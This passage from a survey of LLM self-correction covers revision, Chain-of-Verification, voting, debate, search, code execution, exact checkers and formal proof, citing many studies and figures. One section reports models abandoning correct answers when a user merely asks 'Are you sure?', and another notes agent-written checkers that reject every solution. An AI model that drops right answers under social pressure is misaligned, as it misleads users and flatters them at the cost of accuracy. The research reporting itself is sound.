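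### Problems that are easy to check

Boolean satisfiability is a good test of this, because everything needed to judge an answer is in the question. A problem consists of variables that can each be true or false, and clauses that restrict them. For example,

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

requires that $x_1$ or $x_2$ is true, that $x_1$ is false or $x_3$ is true, and that $x_2$ or $x_3$ is false. The task is to choose values that satisfy every clause. With 20 variables there are over a million combinations, so finding one that works may take a long search. Checking a proposed combination takes only one pass through the clauses. If all three variables above are true, the last clause fails. The failure also shows where to make the repair, since either $x_2$ or $x_3$ has to become false. Changing $x_2$ solves the problem.

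Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models 234 such problems, all of which had a solution. Revision helped every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

The same models gained less on other tasks. These included BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the recovery and harm rates follow from the reported changes:

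| Task | Before | After | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple-choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On satisfiability problems, the model corrected most of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones, so revision would have helped from any starting accuracy below 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it lost more than three quarters of its few right answers and gained a slightly larger number of new ones. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes, and the 2.5-point gain was not statistically significant.

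Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it was to verify answers to each of BBEH's 23 sub-tasks. On average, revision helped more on sub-tasks rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and on those that required more reasoning (correlation 0.54). Scores rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and by 12.7 on calculations with dates and times, but fell by 4.3 on movie recommendations, 3.4 on sarcasm detection and 2.5 on questions about sport. The pattern was weaker within single models, and the raters scored the house puzzles as fairly hard to verify, so ease of verification is only part of the explanation.

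When no answer is clearly right, a model can end up routinely revising its answers. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. The other four models tested scored slightly higher after revising.

The satisfiability results are strong evidence that the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too broad for current models, but they don't show that reviewing an answer is the best use of a second call. The first prompt asked the model to find values that satisfy every clause. The revision prompt also told it to check the clauses one by one and explained how to tell whether each was satisfied. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt added no information about the problem, but the model might have gained some of the same benefit if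 the first prompt had told it to check the clauses before answering. They also didn't compare revision with voting over several answers using the same amount of compute. Huang and colleagues had made that comparison for debate between copies of a model, and voting did better.

### What this means for factual recall

Reviewing an answer is most likely to help when the question contains what the model needs to test the answer, when a failed test suggests how to fix it, and when correct answers reliably pass. Review can also help when the first attempt was rushed or cut short, though a better first attempt may then take less computation. The higher the initial accuracy, the more strictly all these conditions must hold.

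A question about a birthday or a river contains nothing the model can use to check its answer, so the model can only draw on its weights again. The argument from information theory is much harder to rebut in these cases. A second attempt might still recall a fact stored in the weights, as reasoning often does, but it might also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as happened when Qwen3 reasoned about Christmas Island.

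There is little direct evidence about self-correction on factual questions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with HotpotQA, neither model improved by revising answers given from memory, but the test had only 100 questions. The format of the question may also matter. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared open-ended and multiple-choice questions on two sets. One was about ambiguous pronouns, and the other was a small version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The effect of revision differed greatly between the two formats, and the difference depended on the question set. Over five rounds on the pronoun questions, one small reasoning model's accuracy fell from 18.3% to 16.7% when it wrote its own answers, but rose from 28.3% to 32.5% when it chose from a list.

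A model can also withdraw a doubtful answer. All of the results above concern accuracy, which doesn't count a withdrawn answer as correct. But to withdraw an answer, the model only has to detect that it may be wrong, without recalling the right one, so withdrawal doesn't depend on the fourth premise.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 50 right, and then reviews its answers. If it accepts 80% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones, as GPT-5.4 did with Davidson and colleagues' basketball scores, and withdraws the rest, it will keep 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The review would remove 44 of the 50 false statements, but it would count as a failure in most of the studies in this section because accuracy would fall from 50% to 40%. A model reviewing its own answers would probably remove fewer false statements, because models tend to be more lenient with their own mistakes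 and the wrong basketball scores came from the researchers.

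## Separate checking questions, voting and debate

When a model reviews its own answer, the draft is still in the prompt, so the model is more likely to repeat a false claim from it. Researchers have tried to weaken this effect without giving the model outside information. They hide the draft while the model answers checking questions about it, compare several separate answers, or have copies of the model debate.

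### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) divide the review into steps in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In their main example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City.

1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
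3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It revises the list in light of these answers, keeping Trump and dropping Clinton and Bloomberg.

The model could recall the facts that contradicted its own list. To make the list, it had to recall people from the name of a city, and Clinton and Bloomberg both had political careers in New York. Each checking question gave it a person's name and required only the birthplace, which is often easier to recall. On questions like this one, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

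The method has four versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a new prompt that doesn't include the draft. The factored version uses a separate prompt for each question, so the answers can't influence one another either. In factor-and-revise, the model also compares each answer with the draft in a separate prompt and reports any conflict before the final rewrite.

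Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these versions on 56 questions about people's birthplaces and on writing biographies. A separate program used reference documents to judge what share of the claims in each biography was supported.

| Version | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names right | Supported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 55.9% |
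| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | not tested |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 63.7% |
| Factor-and-revise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

The lists improved mainly by getting shorter. The two-step version removed about three quarters of the wrong names, but also over a third of the right ones, and most of the remaining names were still wrong. The biographies lost less correct content, with factor-and-revise cutting unsupported claims from roughly 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and supported claims only from about 9.3 to 8.8. On 418 questions with several short answers each, the factored version also found more of the right answers, which deletion alone cannot do.

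Hiding the draft helped in every test, though some of the differences were small. On a second set of lists, a higher share of the names was right when the factored version used open questions (22%) than when it used yes-or-no questions (19%). ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. An open question such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" doesn't suggest an answer in the same way.

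The same experiments tested chain-of-thought prompting as a remedy for hallucination. When "Let's think step by step" was added to the prompt, Llama 2 70B Chat gave more correct names per list (0.75, up from 0.55) but also more wrong ones (8.92, up from 3.93). The share of supported claims in its biographies hardly changed. The steps seem to have led the model to name more people without helping it reject the wrong ones.

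Separate questions can also raise false alarms. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model writes in a draft that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. When asked separately when Texas seceded from Mexico, it answers 1836, and the comparison is supposed to report an inconsistency. Both dates are correct, because Texas was an independent republic in between. Separate questions can also miss errors: if the model had learned that Clinton was born in New York, its separate answer would confirm the mistake.

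### Later tests of the method

Llama 65B dates from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Tie and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification on the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three difficult question sets. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would raise accuracy for any model that starts below about 84%. On HotpotQA, the set that depends most on factual recall, the rates were 52.1% and 6.7%, but Claude had started at 88.3%, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The paper's cost figures list one model call per question, which suggests that the model could still see its draft answer while checking it.

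Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested the factored version on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using reasoning problems rather than lists of facts. Accuracy rose for six of the eight models on AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell for seven on MathQA, a set of word problems. GPT-OSS-20B made one of the largest gains on AIME, from 21% to 39%, but it solved 61% on its first attempt when prompted to write one reasoning step at a time. Much of the gain from checking may therefore have come from a second chance at problems it had first attempted badly.

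Samanta and colleagues also propose a method in which the model looks for its first faulty step and starts again from there. It returns to its first answer if it reports an error but can't locate one, or if it runs out of attempts. Without this safeguard, revision turned more than half of the right answers wrong in each of these situations. The full method brought GPT-OSS-20B to 63% on AIME, only 2 points above its step-by-step first attempt.

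### Self-consistency

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. A program samples several chains of thought for the same question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer, so the model doesn't have to evaluate its own work. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that the method improved accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points in the original study.

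Suppose each sample has probability $p$ of being right, and all wrong samples give the same answer. A vote among three independent samples is right if at least two of them are:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The vote is right 78% of the time if $p$ is 70%, but only 35% of the time if $p$ is 40%. More votes widen the gap, and with nine the figures are 90% and 27%.

Wrong answers are often less uniform than this. If every wrong sample gave a different answer and the program broke ties at random, three votes would raise 40% to about 50%, because a single right answer would sometimes win a three-way tie. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that with enough samples the right answer almost always wins if it is more likely than any other single answer, even if its probability is well below half. Their bound applies when the number of samples exceeds $K/\Delta^2$, where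 $K$ is the number of possible answers and $\Delta$ is the right answer's lead over the next most likely one. With four options and a lead of 10 percentage points, that means more than 400 samples.

Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes voting return it more consistently, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how much voting will help. A model with a 70% chance of being right on every question gains about 8 percentage points from voting over three samples, but a model that always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong gains nothing.

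Real models fall in between. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, it solved 76.7% of the problems with one sample and 82.5% with a vote among three samples. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the vote would have reached at least 86%.

Voting on a checker's verdicts has the same limitation. Samanta and colleagues asked models nine times whether each answer was correct. A single verdict caught 68.3% of wrong answers, and a majority of nine caught 70.2%. If every verdict had independently had a 68.3% chance of catching each error, a majority of nine would have caught about 88%, so the models evidently missed many of the same errors each time.

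### Disagreement as a warning

A vote returns an answer even when the samples barely agree, but a program can also use the disagreement as a warning. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, compares a response with other samples from the same model and treats claims that the samples don't support as likely hallucinations. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely they are spread:

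$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Three samples that all mean Paris give an entropy of 0. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai give $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three samples.

This suits facts the model never stored, because its guesses are likely to differ each time. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in saying that hallucinations "will appear as inconsistent outliers". If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer in every sample, the entropy will be zero.

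A program can also decline to answer when the samples disagree, but this discards many right answers. Take the model that is right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the program requires three samples to agree, it will give a right answer 34% of the time, give a wrong one 3% of the time, and decline to answer the other 63%. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) found that self-consistency reduced wrong answers mainly by abstaining, which also lost a substantial number of correct ones.

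Some studies apply the names of these methods to procedures that need an answer key. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), "self-consistency" compares each sample with the correct answer, and the "self-verification" prompt includes the correct answer. Like results that rely on oracle labels, the paper's low hallucination rates don't measure how well a model checks its answers without being given the correct one.

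### Debate between copies of a model

Debate lets samples influence one another before the vote. In the version that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may change its own. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the final one. The exchange is meant to help a copy correct a mistake when another copy gives a better argument.

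Du and colleagues reported large gains from debate, but their debate among three copies of a model used more responses than the three-sample vote they compared it with. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full GSM8K test set and matched the number of responses. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. They concluded that debate is another way of making answers consistent, in which the models weigh the answers instead of a program counting them.

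Choi and colleagues explain mathematically why debate might add nothing to a vote. In their model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each response that gives it. Suppose every copy starts with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 6 on a wrong one, so it is right 40% of the time. Out of five responses, two will be right and three wrong on average. Adding these makes the weights 6 and 9, so the copy is still right 40% of the time. A particular debate can raise or lower a copy's belief in the right answer, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

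The argument depends on the copies counting answers without judging the reasoning behind them. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, debate should improve the answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found some evidence of this in debates between small open models. Helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one. Yet debate still had no advantage over voting when both used nine responses, as these averages for 23 models show:

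| Question set | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy had to reread the others' responses. Almost all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

Comparisons between debate and voting can easily favour voting by mistake. Some debates in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments grew too long for the models' input limits, so the models returned empty answers that counted as wrong. After the researchers fixed this, debate's deficit in one comparison fell from 1.84 points to 0.06.

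Debate can also spread errors. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested copies of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that they adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. In some settings, other copies' reasoning led them to abandon correct answers. Debate was no more accurate than having each copy review its own answer alone, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

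### Debate between different models

Different models share fewer mistakes, so debate between them should correct more errors. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But voting also benefits from this variety. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4% and a vote among nine samples from the same models averaged 89.4%. With four different models, the two methods were about equal.

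Combining several small models may therefore work better through voting than through debate. Mixed teams of weaker models sometimes beat their best member by 10 points or more, and this happened more often with voting than with debate. The largest model in the study had 109 billion parameters, so stronger models might still gain more from debate.

Some results favour debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* reports a slight average advantage over voting, with many gains and losses cancelling out. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds confidence estimates and a memory of past experience to debate. With the same number of model calls, this method beat voting on average for all three models tested. The memory may explain part of the gain, since plain voting has no such memory.

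The same paper examined questions that most copies of Qwen3-8B initially answered wrong. On the economics questions in this set, all three debate methods it tested, including its own, ended below 10% accuracy.

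## External feedback from search, code, proof checkers and people

When most copies of a model make the same error, voting and debate tend to preserve it. External feedback comes from a source outside the model, such as a search engine, test run, proof checker or person. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can still get the right answer, Canberra, by looking it up.

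An outside source makes it possible to verify an answer, but the check may cover only part of what the user wants to know, and the model can fail to use the result or interpret it incorrectly.

### Searching for evidence

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let ChatGPT check its answers with a search engine. The model first answered a question step by step from memory. The researchers then prompted it to say what was wrong with the answer, and it wrote search queries to test it. For each query, a program returned up to 400 characters from the top web page. The model compared this text with its answer and could revise the answer up to three times. In one case, the model named Darryl Keen as the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, but the search results showed that Keen had left the post in July 2021 and that Alex Woodman had taken over that September.

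To test whether search caused the improvement, Gou and colleagues removed the tool but kept the prompts, so the model had to make up the evidence itself. They also tested ReAct, a method in which the model searches before it gives any answer. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the answer key on 500 questions from each dataset. AmbigNQ contains everyday questions, some of them ambiguous.

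| Question set | First answer, from memory | Revised with search | Revised with made-up evidence | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 52.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 75.1% | 73.5% | 63.7% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 40.3% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

Revision with search did best on all three sets, and made-up evidence helped much less. ReAct is a fairer comparison than the first answer because it can also search. On HotpotQA, revision with search beat ReAct by only 1.2 points, or six questions.

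Search also made the model a better judge of its own answers. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT judged its answers correctly 54.0% of the time without search and 76.5% with it. In another case, the model had said that Americans won 22 of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics, but withdrew the answer after finding nothing to support it. The number in the answer key was 21, so the search had removed a false statement, although the withdrawal still counted as a failure.

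Accurate search results can lead a model away from a right answer. In one example, ChatGPT was asked for the home city of the conference in which the Tennessee Volunteers play football. It correctly answered Birmingham, Alabama. A search confirmed this, but another result gave Knoxville as the location of the University of Tennessee. ChatGPT then concluded it had answered the wrong question and changed its answer to Knoxville.

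Newer models benefit from search too. OpenAI's 2025 charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* include results on FActScore, a test that uses biographies. Browsing lowered o3's rate from 24.2% to 5.7% and gpt-5-thinking's from 3.7% to 1.0%, so gpt-5-thinking did better without browsing than o3 did with it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in detecting hallucinations, where search helped weaker models most, but they could still lag behind the best models working without it.

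Search helps less when the answer depends on details in specialised documents. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming in three-turn conversations, and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. Web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

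For the questions about research, Fan and colleagues separated wrong references from claims that the cited source did not support:

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Part of the problem was that many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. The figures are approximate, because the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 87.9% of its verdicts about whether a source supported a claim.

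Citation accuracy is higher on some other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of research reports on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Errors can also enter after the search. Many research systems pass information between several agents before one assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three such systems and found that in the two with stronger models, the main problem was that the coordinating agent added wrong citations.

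### Unread pages and false sources

A model can find the right page without reading it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained. Search raised their accuracy in judging claims by 27 to 42 points. But GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three related OpenAI models, often relied on snippets, the short extracts on a results page. It opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched with its built-in tool.

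Luna was asked in one prompt, dated 8 August 2026, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same search results. Of the answers based only on snippets, 6.4% were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. Models may skip pages more often on certain kinds of questions, which could explain some of this difference, so the researchers also put the relevant page in the prompt. Of 50 outdated claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt.

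The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the page, down from 16. Walters and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the model's layers as it answered questions about footballers who had changed clubs. In the failed cases, the page raised the new club above the old one partway through the upper layers, but the model's parametric knowledge moved the old club back above it in the final layers.

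Search can also return false sources. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used four invented worlds with 15,476 articles, so that models could not answer from memory. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 18.2% when the researchers put a single false article at the top of the first search results. Several other articles supported the correct answer, and the model could search almost without limit, but the models tested rarely searched further when sources conflicted. False articles should do less damage in ordinary searches, because the researchers designed these ones to mislead and the models had no background knowledge to compare them with.

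Search results can also show that people use a phrase without showing that the thing it names exists. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examined recommendations of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. With search enabled, 49.4% of the distinct skill names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended matched no existing skill, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini.

### Running code

Running a program shows whether it crashes and what it produces. Self-debugging, which Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, feeds error messages and test results back to the model, which then rewrites its code. Reflexion, from the same year, adds a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what may have gone wrong and uses it in the next attempt. Reflexion's experiments on question answering relied on oracle labels to signal when to stop, but for programming, test results can provide that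 signal.

A program that runs without errors can still solve the wrong problem. Gou and colleagues also had ChatGPT write short programs to solve the GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when the model revised its programs using their output and error messages. It rose to 77.0% when the model revised them without this information, so running the code accounted for only a small part of the gain.

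The errors explain why. Of the 363 programs that were wrong at first, only 21 crashed or contained invalid code. Another 61 gave an unreasonable result, such as 6.67 guests at a party, which can alert the model to a mistake. The other 281 ran normally and gave a plausible but wrong answer. In one problem, 20% of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The program subtracted both percentages from 100 and returned 55%, but the right answer is 60%. ChatGPT said this program was correct, but then rewrote it and got 60%.

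Tests can catch errors in a program by comparing its output with an expected result. But passing them shows only that the program gives the expected results for the inputs tested. Suppose a program identifies leap years by checking whether the year is divisible by 4. It passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but wrongly calls 1900 a leap year. The expected results may also be wrong, especially if the same model wrote the program and the tests, because both can contain the same misinterpretation of the task.

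### Checkers written by agents

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could write programs that accept every valid solution to a task and reject every invalid one. The 222 tasks included handling a bank customer's request and fixing a bug in a software library. The researchers ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the agents had not seen.

Across 19 models, the checkers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with 67.4% of valid solutions accepted and 94.6% of invalid ones rejected. At those rates, if half of all solutions are valid, an accepted solution has a 93% chance of being valid and a rejected one still has a 26% chance.

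Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. In a separate set of experiments with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers in each condition rejected every solution, and these accounted for at least 93% of the false rejections. For one banking task, the agent listed the tools a solution could use but left out a permitted tool for looking up a customer's past disputes, so its checker rejected all nine valid solutions.

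The agents could test their checkers before submitting them. In the failures that Yin, Chen and colleagues examined closely, some agents tried only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions, so the tests passed. Others submitted a checker without ever getting it to accept a correct solution. Running code gives an outside result, but the agent decides what to run, so its misunderstanding of a task can affect both the checker and the tests.

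Established benchmarks have faulty checks too. The researchers began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original materials. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### Exact checkers and repeated attempts

For some problems, a program can check answers directly against the rules, accepting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one. Unlike an oracle label, this check does not require the correct answer in advance, so it can be used in practice.

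Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared such checkers with GPT-4's critiques of its own answers. They used 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24
- graph colouring, which involves colouring the points of a network so that connected points never match
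- Blocksworld, which involves planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same task with the words disguised

GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each problem. In one condition, feedback from the exact checker indicated only that an answer was wrong, and in another it also identified the first error. In the last condition, GPT-4 got no feedback, and the program repeated the original prompt until the checker accepted an answer or 15 attempts had failed.

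| Task | One attempt | Own critique | Exact checker, "wrong" only | Exact checker, first error named | Exact checker, same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4's own critiques lowered its accuracy on three of the four tasks. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, which helps explain why it abandoned right answers. Newer models can be much better at this. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, kept all its right answers when it reviewed its answers to satisfiability problems.

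With an exact checker, accuracy rose on every task. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a right one. The results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld support this, since repeating the prompt worked about as well as giving feedback. On Game of 24, feedback did better over 15 rounds, but 25 repeated attempts reached 42%. Repeated attempts also take less compute, because the prompt doesn't include earlier failures. Their conclusion understates the exception of Blocksworld, where naming the first error brought accuracy to 87%, while 25 repeated attempts reached only 72%.

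The extra attempts helped only because the checker could pick out a correct one. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, accuracy was 6% on Game of 24 and 14% on graph colouring, close to that of a single attempt. An exact checker also detects when every attempt has failed, so the system can abstain. With 25 attempts at Game of 24, the system could give 42 right answers, no wrong ones and 58 abstentions.

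The content of the feedback may matter more for factual questions, because a search can supply a fact the model never stored. Gou and colleagues compared search-based revision of wrong answers with choosing the best of several new attempts, using the answer key in both cases. Revision scored 3.3 points higher on average for ChatGPT, but results for the Llama 2 models were mixed.

### Formal proof

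Lean extends exact checking to mathematical proofs. It is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. For example, a proof that cancels a factor of $x$ from both sides of an equation must first establish that $x$ is not zero. The kernel rejects the proof if it omits this step, which a human reader might not notice.

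In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. No one could check a proof that long by reading it, but Lean's kernel checks the finished proof however Claude arrived at it, so people can accept the result without trusting Claude's chain of thought.

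People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they mean. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, the values of $s$ for which the function equals zero. It states that apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has real part ½. Textbooks usually introduce the function as

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

This sum has a finite value only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. If someone stated the theorem for that region alone, "every zero has real part ½" would be true simply because there are no zeros, and Lean would accept a short proof that has no bearing on the real problem. Reviewers therefore have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, and check that the proof assumes no extra axioms, which is much less work than checking the proof itself.

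Most factual claims cannot be checked this way. For example, Lean can confirm what follows from a person's date of birth, but someone has to supply the date.

### Challenges from people

A person can correct a model with evidence or simply express doubt. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of doubt with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions from seven classification tasks. A simulated user then challenged their answers, right or wrong.

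| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 points |
| User disagrees and claims a PhD in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 points |
| User says a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 points |

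The 17% average drop that Laban and colleagues highlight includes the more forceful challenges. Averaged over all five challenges, the drop was 6.4 points for GPT-4 and 35.1 points for Claude 1.3.

The models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they usually had more right answers to lose. The challenge put pressure on the models without helping them verify their answers, because the simulated user was just as likely to question a right answer as a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, being questioned should not have changed a model's confidence.

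The experiment used models from 2023, but Zhang's 2026 experiments, in which pressing models to switch did more harm than good, suggest the same conclusion.

Doubt from a real user can be informative, since someone who knows the subject is more likely to object to a wrong answer. But a model usually can't tell whether the user knows better, so it helps if the user gives a reason. A model can look up the claim that Enrique Lores became PayPal's CEO in March, but "Are you sure?" gives it no claim to check.

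People can also check the answer themselves, though this can be slow. For *HalluHard*, two postgraduates took around ten hours to check just over 120 claims about research papers, because they first had to understand the papers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. Checking a simple fact can be much quicker. When models in Walters and colleagues' experiments gave an outdated answer with a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so a reader who opened the link would usually have found the mistake.

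## Training models to check and correct themselves

External feedback can also come earlier, during training. A program marks the model's attempts against an answer key, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make behaviour that scores well more likely. After training, the model answers without the key. Huang and colleagues tested prompts in 2023, so their result left open whether training could teach a model to correct itself.

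### Why imitating corrections fails

An obvious approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model answered each problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again.

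One method of building the training examples, STaR, kept only revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. A version of each set also included examples in which a right answer stayed right. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
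|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
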